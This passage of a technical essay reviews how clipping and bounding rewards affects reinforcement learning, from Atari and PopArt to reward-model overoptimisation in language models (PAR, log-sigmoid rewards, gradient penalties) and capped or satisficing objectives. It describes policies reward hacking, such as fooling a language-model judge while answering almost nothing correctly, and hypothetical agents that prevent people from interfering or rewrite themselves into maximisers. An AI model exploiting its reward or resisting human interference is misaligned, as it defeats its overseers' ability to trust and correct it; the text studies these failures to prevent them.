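The problem of scale is worse when a single network learns every game at once. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained such agents on the same 57 games. Games with high returns produce larger updates and take up more of the network's limited capacity. Clipping only partly corrects this, since a game that gives 1 point every second still has higher returns than one that gives 1 point every minute.

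Their version of PopArt keeps a separate mean and standard deviation for each game. The need for this is plain from the numbers the agent learned without clipping, when the mean exceeded 2,500 for Crazy Climber but never rose above 15 for Bowling. They added the method to IMPALA, an existing DeepMind system that trains on many games in parallel, and compared median scores on the scale from random to human play:

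| Agent | Trained with clipped rewards | Trained with unclipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with PopArt | 110.7% | 107.0% |

(The text of the paper gives 101% for the last figure.) A median of 0.3% means that IMPALA played barely better than random, or worse, on at least half the games, which Hessel and colleagues describe as no learning at all. A second baseline, which had a separate value estimate for each game but no normalisation, failed in the same way. The improvement therefore came from the rescaling, not from the extra parameters that PopArt's separate estimates require.

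Plain IMPALA did far better with the distorted, clipped reward than with the accurate one, because it could learn from the clipped reward. With normalisation, removing the clip did little harm, but it also did not raise the median, even though the agent was now training on the score that the test measured.

### Clipping as protection against noise

Another argument for clipping is that it makes rewards less noisy. Clipping never moves two rewards further apart, so it cannot increase their variance. Suppose an action earns 1 point 99% of the time and 100 points otherwise. Clipping at 1 reduces the standard deviation from 9.85 to zero. This helps if the 100 points are a measurement error, but if they are what the agent should be pursuing, it loses the reason to take the action.

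*Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting where most of the noise comes from the source of the reward. In one task, an agent moves a small window over an image to find a handwritten digit, while a classifier learns to name the digit from what the window shows. The agent's reward depends on the probability q that the classifier gives to the correct label. Early in training the classifier is poor, so the reward is unreliable and the agent learns to look in the wrong places, which gives the classifier little to learn from.

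The usual reward here is log q − log p, where p is the label's probability before the agent has looked at anything (0.1 if the ten digits are equally common). Li and colleagues proposed

$$r = \max(q - p,\ 0)$$

This clip sets a floor of zero on the linear reward, rather than a cap. The rationale is that looking at an image should rarely make the correct label less likely than it was beforehand, so if the classifier's probability for that label (q) is below the prior probability (p), this probably reflects the classifier's inexperience. If p is 0.1 and q falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the logarithmic reward falls from −1.61 to −2.30, although the classifier's estimate has hardly changed. The clipped linear reward is zero in both cases.

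They also tested the reward on a simulated robot that counts partly hidden objects and on an agent that must invent distinguishable ways of moving through four rooms. With three runs per method, the clipped linear reward led to the fastest learning and highest accuracy on the digit and counting tasks. In the four rooms, it clearly beat the logarithmic reward and nearly matched a more complicated method that uses several classifiers. When they used a fully trained classifier in the digit task, all the rewards performed about equally well, which suggests that the clipped linear reward had done better because it coped better with noise.

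These results are weaker evidence for clipping than they appear. The logarithmic reward in the main comparisons also had a floor at zero, so the gain over it came from the linear form. The difference between the two forms matters most when there are many labels. In the four-room task, the agent had 128 skills to tell apart, so p was about 0.008. A rise in q from 0.01 to 0.02, where both rewards are above the floor, adds 0.69 to the logarithmic reward but only 0.01 to the linear one. Li and colleagues report only that clipping itself generally gave similar or better performance.

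A floor can also introduce a bias. If the correct reward is zero and the classifier is equally likely to put it 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low, the errors cancel on average. With a floor of zero, only the errors that are too high remain, and the reward averages 0.025. Clipping therefore makes the reward steadier but biased, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how noisy the original reward was.

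### Clipped progress rewards for language-model agents

Language-model agents that shop on a website or carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation may take dozens of steps before learning whether they have succeeded. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, reward the steps in between. A second language model reads each attempt and marks which of the task's requirements each step met, broke or repaired. A fixed formula turns these marks into a potential Φ between 0 and 1, the share of requirements currently met, with less weight on those that depend on a broken one. Apart from a constant factor, the reward for step t is

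$$\tilde{r}_t = \mathrm{clip}(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1},\ -\kappa,\ \kappa)$$

κ was 0.3 in most of the experiments. The clip keeps the rewards for single steps on a scale comparable to the reward for finishing the task, which is similar to DQN's reason for clipping.

Without the clip (κ = 1) and without discounting, the loss for breaking something and the gain for repairing it cancel, as in potential-based shaping. The clip upsets this balance. Chen and colleagues describe a chain of three requirements, each depending on the one before. If the agent breaks the first, it loses credit for that one, and the other two count for only 37% and 14% of their normal weight:

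| Event | Potential afterwards | Unclipped reward | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three requirements met | 1.000 | – | – |
| Agent breaks the first | 0.168 | −0.832 | −0.3 |
| Agent corrects the mistake | 0.667 | +0.499 | +0.3 |
| Agent meets the first requirement again | 1.000 | +0.333 | +0.3 |
| Total for the cycle | | 0 | +0.3 |

The clip reduces one large loss by more than it reduces the two smaller gains, so the agent earns a net reward of 0.3 for breaking something and then restoring it. Chen and colleagues therefore do not claim that their reward preserves the best policy. They add that discounting and normalisation within groups can keep gains and losses from cancelling out even without a clip.

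They then checked whether agents exploited the loophole. In saved attempts at shopping, household and mathematics tasks, the clip changed the reward on 0.4% to 5.2% of steps. In three household training runs totalling 57,600 attempts, the agent broke and repaired a requirement in 1.2% to 1.5% of attempts. On average the clip took away slightly more reward than it added, and neither figure rose during training. This is reassuring for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 150 steps, but a more capable agent, or one trained for longer, might still discover the cycle.

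Tighter clipping more clearly hurt performance on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. There, a model of the same size completed 63.0% of purchases correctly with κ = 0.3 and 67.7% with κ = 1. A model trained without any progress rewards reached 65.9%, so adding them with the tighter clip was worse than leaving them out. Chen and colleagues explain that opening or abandoning a product can change many requirements at once, and the clip cuts these large changes. For example, an agent that abandons a product after meeting five of eight requirements specific to it loses 0.625 in potential but receives a penalty of only 0.3. It can then regain the full 0.625 by meeting the requirements one at a time on another product. Each WebShop score averages four evaluations of one trained model on the same 256 tasks, so the comparison does not show how much the gap would vary between training runs.

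## Does a bounded reward stop a language model from exploiting its reward model?

Clipping an Atari score loses information, because a high score in the game is a real achievement. A very high score from a reward model may only mean that the policy has found replies the reward model misjudges, so limiting such scores could help, provided the limit takes more reward from the misjudged replies than from the good ones.

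### How the proxy and true quality come apart

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure in detail how true quality changes as a language model is optimised against a learned reward. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies with it and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, first using PPO without a KL penalty and separately using best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

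The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy, and found that the gold score followed a simple curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \delta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \delta \log d)$$

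The constants α and δ depend on the method and the proxy. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at log d = α/δ − 1 and returns to its starting level at log d = α/δ, where the policy's KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. With best-of-n sampling, the score returns to its starting level at four times the peak's divergence. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

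Larger proxies had a smaller δ, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size had little effect on when the gold score peaked, which happened at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing replies with high proxy scores then raises the true reward half as much as the proxy score, but the true reward never declines. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mostly from replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer replies were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well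 after it stops helping.

In their experiments, a KL penalty did not change how much gold reward the policy earned at a given distance from its starting point. It only made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping early, though they caution that this result may depend on the training settings. The curve also appears in methods that learn directly from preference data, without a separately trained reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

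Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution. They prove that a policy with a KL budget of K, informed by M comparisons, can raise the average true reward by at most

$$\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

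standard deviations, where p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise this ceiling. Data raises it slowly. With p = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million increases it by about 21%. Aouad and colleagues then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and a curve of this general form accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

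In this model, the comparison data limits how good a result a policy can reach, however designers turn the comparisons into a reward. Bounding or reshaping the proxy reward therefore cannot raise that limit, though it may help a policy reach it or avoid falling below it later.

### What a bound guarantees

A bound does give one firm guarantee when training includes a KL penalty of strength β. For a single prompt, the policy with the highest average reward after the penalty is

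$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

Solving the first equation for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z − β D(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* maximizes the objective.

Suppose every reward lies between a and c. Then Z, an average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's replies, is at least exp(a/β), and no reply has a weight above exp(c/β). Dividing one by the other gives

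$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \le e^{(c-a)/\beta}$$

No reply can become more than exp((c − a)/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy, however inaccurate its reward-model score is.

Suppose a policy's ordinary replies all earn 0, but once in a million replies it writes an exploit that the reward model scores at 3. With β = 0.1, the exploit's weight grows by a factor of exp(30), about 10 trillion, and the best policy writes the exploit almost every time. With the reward capped at 1, the factor is exp(10), about 22,000, and the exploit makes up 2.2% of the best policy's replies.

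| KL penalty β | Exploit's share at reward 3 | Exploit's share with a cap at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 77% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | over 99.999% | 2.2% |
| 0.07 | over 99.999% | 62% |
| 0.05 | over 99.999% | 99.8% |

The protection disappears quickly as β shrinks, because the guarantee depends only on the ratio of the reward's range to β. For a one-in-a-million exploit, the protection is lost at a ratio of about 14, the natural logarithm of a million. Rarer exploits allow a higher ratio. Nobody knows in advance how rare the worst exploit is, so a designer cannot use this formula alone to choose a safe cap.

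The formula also describes the policy that perfect optimisation would produce. Real training stops earlier, so a policy can remain far from an exploit that the bound permits.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Without a bound on the reward, a policy can sometimes collect an enormous proxy reward while hardly moving from the reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this is possible when the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does for financial returns.

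The construction moves a little probability onto extremely high-scoring replies. If the chance that a reply scores above t is originally 1/t³, for t of at least 1, raising it to 10/t adds roughly 10 points or more to the average score when t is large. At t = 1,000, the policy writes such replies 1% of the time, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, it writes them once in 100,000 replies, and the average still rises by at least 10 points, but the divergence is only 0.0003, so a KL penalty barely increases. If the high scores are errors, the policy's true quality is no better than before, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

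If each reply's reward is bounded, the average reward can't rise much while the KL divergence stays small. Pinsker's inequality limits the rise to the reward's range multiplied by the square root of half the KL divergence. With a range of 1 and a divergence of 0.0003, the gain is at most about 0.012.

The bound has to apply to the reward for each reply, not only to the average. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that caps the average reward and penalises divergence from a reference policy. A policy can then get close to the cap with a handful of extreme replies and otherwise keep divergence low, which leaves it about as good as the reference policy. They also warn that a bound can misspecify the reward, as when clipping leads a stock-trading agent to ignore the size of very large gains or losses.

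To test whether reward models have heavy tails, the team scored 30,000 random sequences of tokens with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 sequences from a chat model with the larger of the two. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though one test on random text was ambiguous. The team also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best one in 1% of cases would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 and gained less than 0.03 in average reward, far less than heavy-tailed rewards would allow for the same divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out rarer and more extreme scores.

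Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward model's errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes true quality rise without limit. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw true quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails, because the features that fool a reward model often also make a reply worse. Overoptimisation therefore does not require heavy tails, and bounding the reward to remove them does not prevent the overoptimisation that happens without them.

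### Log-sigmoid rewards

A designer who wants a bound still has to decide where to put it and how the reward should approach it. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a curve from a definition of success. They call a reply good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference reply, and they want training to favour replies in proportion to a power of the probability that they are good. The best policy under a KL penalty weights replies by exp(reward/β), so the reward has to be the logarithm of that probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is

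$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This reward approaches an upper limit of 0 but has no lower limit. It rises almost linearly when the score is well below the reference score, and soon flattens above it.

Suppose one reply beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9%. Few readers would notice the difference, and a reward model is unlikely to measure it reliably. But their raw scores differ by 2.3 points, so at β = 1 training on raw scores favours the second reply by a factor of 10. The log-sigmoid reward favours it by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. At β = 0.1 the factors are about 11 billion for raw scores and 1.09 for the log-sigmoid reward.

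The logarithm also makes it possible to add rewards for different qualities. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given reply, the sum of the two transformed rewards is the logarithm of the probability that the reply is good in both respects. A very high score for one quality can therefore no longer make up for failure in the other. A reply with a 90% chance of being good in each respect scores better than one with chances of 45% and 99%, although the sums of their raw scores are equal.

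Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the transformation on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. For helpfulness, they set the reference at the estimated 85th percentile of the initial policy's scores for each prompt. For harmlessness, they used a stock refusal. At every distance from the initial policy, models trained on the transformed reward won more often than those trained on the raw reward, as judged by both a larger reward model and a separate language model. Training on the raw reward had also encouraged models to format replies as lists and tell users to consult a professional, and the transformed reward reduced both shortcuts.

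Using zero as the reference point for every prompt made results worse than using the unmodified reward. The same raw score can be poor for one prompt and excellent for another, so a fixed reference may flatten the reward before the policy has learned anything useful.

### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm and use the probability itself. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), compares a reply's score with those of M replies from the initial policy and averages the results:

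$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big)$$

The reward lies between 0 and 1 and is the reward model's estimate of how often the new reply would beat one of the old replies.

Two design principles led them to this formula. The first is to bound the reward. The second is to let it grow quickly at the start of training and then level off gradually. A trained policy starts out close to the policy that wrote the reference replies, so its scores differ from theirs by about zero on average, which is where the sigmoid σ is steepest. The slopes in this table show how much the reward changes for a small change in the proxy score:

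| Proxy score minus reference | PAR reward | PAR slope | Log-sigmoid reward | Log-sigmoid slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | −4.018 | 0.982 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.105 | −2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | −0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | −0.018 | 0.018 |

Moving from 0 to 1 on the proxy adds 0.23 to the PAR reward, while moving from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. The incentive to raise the score is strongest where higher scores still tend to mean better replies, and it weakens where they increasingly reflect the reward model's mistakes. A hard ceiling at 5 would reward every point up to 5 equally. Fu and colleagues also tried a sigmoid shifted to the right, which starts almost flat and is steepest 3 points above the reference. With this reward, the model learned more slowly at first and hacked the reward later.

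Their main experiments used Gemma2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and a reward model that predicted preferences correctly about 70% of the time. They trained each policy with PPO for one epoch (one pass through the data). DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained policy's replies with the initial model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general requests. The win rates below are corrected for reply length, and 50% means no improvement.

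| Treatment of the proxy score | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Rescale between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

(The team picked the best checkpoint by its win rate on a separate test set, so the final policy can do better on AlpacaEval.)

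PAR kept its gains to the end of training, while the policy trained on the raw score lost almost every comparison. The raw-score policy answered one request for help with presentation slides with ornate nonsense. PAR's lead over the next best method is 3.8 percentage points, or 4.4 without the length correction, both less than the "at least 5" claimed in the abstract. PAR also held up better over a second epoch than rescaling the reward or averaging the weights of several reward models.

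The best-checkpoint column shows that every method reached roughly the same quality at some point, including training with no treatment. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does not improve peak performance and that reward hacking is "ultimately unavoidable" if training goes on long enough. PAR's practical benefit is that it gives designers more time to stop training. This helps when they have no reliable way to measure true quality and so can't tell when it has peaked, but someone who could detect the peak would gain little from PAR.

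The poor result for clipping shows why the type of bound matters. Clipping's limits follow the running mean, so they rise with the policy's scores and never form a fixed ceiling. When Fu and colleagues imposed a fixed ceiling on the raw score, lowering it reduced reward hacking.

The log-sigmoid reward is harder to explain, because at high scores its slope is nearly the same as PAR's. Part of the explanation may be that its curve is centred on the 85th percentile of the initial policy's scores, so it starts to flatten at a higher proxy score than PAR's does. It also has no lower bound, and large negative rewards can make training unstable even though they don't encourage an exploit. The abstract of an earlier version of *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* requires only an upper bound, which the log-sigmoid reward has, but the later version requires a bounded reward.

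Instability seems to explain much of the collapse under PPO. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict returns, and Fu and colleagues argue that large rewards make its predictions erratic, which leads to overly aggressive updates. When they switched to GRPO, which has no critic, they saw no reward hacking even with the raw score, and PAR was only slightly better late in training. The collapse under PPO may therefore combine exploitation of the reward model with a failure of the critic. If so, PAR's advantage could be much smaller in systems without a critic.

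GRPO also undoes some of the flattening. If a group consists of two replies that score 5 and 6 points above a single reference, their PAR rewards are 0.993 and 0.998, but GRPO's normalisation gives them advantages of −1 and 1, the same as it would with the raw scores. Flattening restrains GRPO only when a group also contains replies from the steep part of the curve, or when a KL penalty outweighs the reward.

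The guarantee from the KL penalty cannot explain PAR's success either. Fu and colleagues set β to 0.005 in their standard runs. With a reward between 0 and 1, a reply can then become up to exp(200), or about 10⁸⁷, times more likely, which is no limit in practice. Exploits could still dominate the policy that training would eventually reach, so PAR must have worked by changing the course of training.

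Fu and colleagues give two theorems in support of PAR, but neither shows which curve is best. The first bounds the variance of returns by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. They used γ = 1, which makes the bound infinite, although a final reward between 0 and 1 has limited variance anyway. The second proves that using the preference probability directly as the reward is less noisy than using any random reward with the same average, such as one decided by a weighted coin toss. It does not compare the sigmoid with curves that have different averages.

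### What a bound cannot fix

The sigmoid and its logarithm are increasing functions, so an exploit that the reward model scores above an honest reply still scores higher after either transformation. Suppose an honest reply scores 1 point above the reference and an exploit scores 3. Their PAR rewards are 0.73 and 0.95. At β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the exploit against the honest reply by about 9, compared with 490 million for the raw scores. At β = 0.005, it multiplies them by about 10¹⁹ even with PAR. A smooth bound would also leave the invented details and evasive answers that policies learned from flawed reward models ranked above honest replies wherever the reward model scored them higher.

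A hard cap differs because it can give an honest reply and an exploit the same reward. If the cap is 1 and both earn 1, the best policy keeps their relative odds exactly as they were in the reference policy. For example, if the reference policy writes honest replies that reach the cap 1% of the time and the exploit once in a million replies, the honest ones remain 10,000 times as common, however small β is. This protection works only if honest replies often reach the cap. The equal rewards also remove the incentive to do better than the cap, and they leave nothing to push the exploit's share back down if training happens to raise it.

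### Training where the reward is more accurate

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward as it is and try to steer the policy toward replies that the proxy scores accurately. They add a penalty for the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the average proxy reward J responds to small changes in the policy's parameters φ:

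$$\max_{\phi}\; J(\phi) - \lambda\, \|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

The penalty favours flat maxima, where a small change to the parameters hardly affects the reward, over sharp ones. The argument for this is that true quality usually changes gradually between similar replies. If two replies are nearly the same but one scores 3 points higher, the proxy implies that people would prefer it 95% of the time. If the true difference is at most half a point, they would prefer it no more than 62% of the time. A policy on a sharp peak often produces such pairs, so the proxy must be inaccurate there.

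Computing the penalty's effect requires a second gradient. The method moves the parameters slightly along the first gradient, calculates the gradient again and uses the difference between the two to adjust the update. In one set of experiments, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the replies.

Ackermann and colleagues first looked for a link between gradient size and the proxy's accuracy while training a summarisation model with periodic reference resets, like those in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. After each reset, the gradient grew sharply, then shrank as the reward levelled off. The proxy's error on the policy's own replies shrank along with the gradient. Resets raised the win rate substantially for three of four models, from 62% to 78% in one case, and made almost no difference for the fourth.

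Ackermann and colleagues found that lowering β could not match the benefit of resets, which supports their view that the course of training matters as well as the final optimum. If only the optimum mattered, resets should make exploitation worse. Each reset lets the policy multiply a response's odds by exp(r/β) again, so the best policy after two rounds is the same as with half the KL penalty. In the earlier example with a cap at 1 and β = 0.1, a second round would raise the exploit's probability from 2.2% to 99.8%.

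They then applied the gradient penalty directly, without a KL penalty, to small models from the Qwen 2.5 family:

| Task and source of reward | Parameters | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| General requests, reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| General requests, reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
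| School mathematics, fixed rules | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| School mathematics, fixed rules | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| School mathematics, language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| School mathematics, language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

(The first three rows give win rates against reference replies, and the others give the share of correct answers.)

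The gradient penalty helped most with the language-model judge, which was easy to fool. Without regularisation, the larger policy learned to get high marks from the judge while answering almost nothing correctly, although it had solved 37.5% of the problems before training. The penalty also helped when fixed rules checked the answers. Without it, the policy over-optimised the easy reward for correct formatting. On the most difficult group in a harder set of mathematics problems, the unregularised policy's accuracy fell from 15.2% after 250 steps to 14.3% after 1,000, while accuracy with the gradient penalty rose from 15.4% to 16.2%.

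Unlike a bound, this method can in principle steer a policy away from an exploit that scores highest, if the exploit sits on a sharp peak. It would not work against a broad region of wrongly rewarded replies, such as a reward model that favours long replies in general might create. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty might even draw the policy into such a region. Their proof also assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and neither assumption fits a mathematics problem where one altered digit makes the answer wrong.

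The study compares gradient penalties with KL penalties and resets but not with PAR or any other bounded reward, so it is unclear whether gradient penalties or bounded rewards would do better on the same task. Combining the two might also make the gradient penalty less effective. A saturating reward is nearly flat wherever scores are very high, even around an exploit that would be a sharp peak in the raw score, so the penalty would do little to steer training away from that exploit.

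## Would an agent with a capped objective stop at enough?

Designers put bounds on a language model's rewards to limit the effect of scoring errors. A cap might also give an agent a stopping point, because it has nothing more to gain once it has earned the maximum. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists "reward capping" among ten possible defences against reward hacking.

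Most of the later arguments are about an idealised agent that understands its surroundings and always chooses the policy with the highest expected return. Trained policies only approximate such an agent, so these arguments show what a capped objective favours, not what every trained model will do.

### Capping each step or the total

Amodei and colleagues expected a cap to deter strategies with a small chance of a very large reward. Suppose a robot earns one point for each mess it cleans up in an office, and a normal day's work earns 50. A risky scheme has a 1% chance of earning 10,000 points and otherwise earns nothing, so it averages 100 and beats ordinary cleaning. With the day's total capped at 50, the scheme averages only 0.5.

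They also gave two limits of capping. First, a cap cannot stop a robot from closing its eyes if its reward depends on how little dirt it sees. A robot with its eyes closed sees no dirt, so under any cap it earns the same reward as it would in a clean office.

Second, designers may need to cap the total reward instead of the reward at each step. With a cap of one point per minute, the robot can still earn 480 points in an eight-hour shift. Cleaning up the 50 messes already in the office earns 50 points, and the robot can earn the other 430 by making new messes and cleaning them up. Clipped Atari rewards leave the same incentive. A cap of 50 on the day's total removes any reason to go past 50, but on a day with only 40 messes the robot would still gain by making and cleaning up ten more.

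### The certainty objection

Even a well-chosen cap on the total doesn't guarantee that the agent stops. Suppose an agent earns 1 if it has made at least ten paperclips and 0 otherwise. If it is 99% sure that it has made ten, its expected reward is 0.99. Counting them again might raise its confidence to 99.9%, a gain of 0.009, and a further check might add 0.0009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so an agent with no better option keeps checking. The cap doesn't limit the resources it uses to become more certain, so it might also make spare paperclips, build better sensors or prevent people from interfering.

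A penalty for effort can stop this. If each check subtracts 0.001 from the reward, the agent makes the first check but not the second. However, the designers then have to set a penalty for everything the agent might use or damage, and anything they forget goes unpenalized. This is much the same problem as writing a correct reward.

The objection applies most clearly to agents that plan using a model of the world. An agent that learns by trial and error would need thousands of attempts to tell a policy that succeeds 99.99% of the time from one that succeeds 99.9% of the time, so training may never teach it to seek the extra certainty.

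### Satisficers that become maximisers

A satisficer accepts any plan that reaches a set level of expected reward. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) considered one with a target of nine paperclips. Once it is 90% sure of having made ten, its expected number is nine, so it has no reason to seek more certainty.

Armstrong argued that satisficers, which aim only to reach a set target, could be as dangerous as maximisers. An agent that maximises paperclips will make at least as many on average as one that doesn't. A satisficer that can rewrite its own program could therefore acceptably reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser, and this may be easier than working out a complicated plan.

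Several readers replied that a satisficer already expecting nine paperclips has no reason to change. Another reader described a game show in which a satisficer would have a reason. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine, gets eight paperclips if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she expects 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten, which raises her expectation to nine, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser. She could avoid this by committing to a strategy before the toss, but the only strategy that meets her target in this game is to refuse the nine, as a maximiser would.

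A ban on self-modification would not solve the problem, because a satisficer could build a separate maximiser. Requiring that the agent's expected reward never fall below the target again would not help either. Armstrong pointed out that such an agent could blind itself or switch itself off, since its expectation cannot fall if it receives no new information.

These examples show that a satisficer could become a maximiser, but they don't show that it will. The definition of a satisficer doesn't specify which acceptable plan it chooses, and the danger depends on that choice. An agent that takes the first acceptable plan it finds might build a maximiser, while one that prefers ordinary methods probably wouldn't.

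### Rewards that fall past the target

A reward that merely flattens still gives the agent some reason to collect more. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore suggest a utility that falls once the total passes a target ω:

$$u = -\Big|\,\omega - \sum_t \gamma^t r_t\,\Big|$$

An agent with a target of ten resources scores highest when it gathers exactly ten, and scores lower if it takes more. Vamplew and colleagues propose training policies for several targets at once, so that people can compare the results before choosing one. Learning is harder than with ordinary rewards because the value of the next unit depends on how many the agent already has. The agent must keep track of its past rewards, as it would with a cap on the total.

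This utility discourages excess, but whether it also discourages gambling and excessive checking depends on how designers apply it. They can calculate the utility of each possible outcome and then take the average, or average the outcomes first and calculate the utility of that average. Suppose N is the number of paperclips and the agent has three plans, each of which makes none if it fails:

| Objective | 99% chance of ten | 99.9% chance of ten | One-in-100,000 chance of a million |
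|---|---|---|---|
| Capped total: average of min(N, 10) | 9.90 | 9.99 | 0.0001 |
| Falling utility of each outcome | −0.10 | −0.01 | −20.0 |
| Falling utility of the average | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Satisficer: average of at least nine | accepts | accepts | accepts |

An agent that maximises the capped total or the falling utility of each outcome rejects the gamble, but it still prefers the second plan for its extra certainty. If the agent maximises the falling utility of the average instead, the gamble is the best plan because it averages exactly ten. The satisficer doesn't need the extra certainty, but it also accepts the gamble. As Kwa and colleagues warned about language models, a limit on the average reward leaves room for rare, extreme results.

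### Aspiration-based agents

An aspiration-based agent aims for an acceptable range instead of a maximum. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give an agent one or more measurements and specify where the expected totals of those measurements should fall. One example is an instruction to buy ten apples or oranges for at most €1 each.

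The agent works out which expected totals it can reach from each state and after each action, then updates its target as it goes. Suppose the target is 6, and an action can lead to expected totals between 4 and 12. The target is a quarter of the way up that range. If the action leads with equal probability to a state with a range of 2 to 6 or one with a range of 6 to 18, the agent adopts a target a quarter of the way up the new range. The new target is either 3 or 9, which average to the original target of 6. If the agent prefers an action that can reach only 8 when its target is 10, it can choose at random between that action and one for which it aims at 12. The full method uses target ranges instead of single targets, narrowing them where necessary.

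Such an agent could avoid both problems in the table by using two measurements. Suppose it aims for an average of nine to ten paperclips and a 95% to 99% probability of making at least ten. The first plan satisfies both conditions. The gamble fails the second. The plan with a 99.9% chance also fails the second because it is above the range, so the agent has no reason to keep checking.

Many policies may meet the same aspiration, so the agent can choose between them on other grounds. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that make the total less variable, keep the agent close to a default policy, or avoid states from which it could cause disorder in its surroundings. They advise against fully optimising these criteria, since that could bring back the problems of maximisation. Instead, they suggest that the agent choose at random, with safer actions more likely.

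Their guarantee assumes an accurate model of a finite environment in which no state recurs. It also covers only what the agent measures, so a robot that aims to see very little dirt can still meet its target by closing its eyes. If the target is at the top of the feasible range, the agent has to maximise.

### Quantilizers

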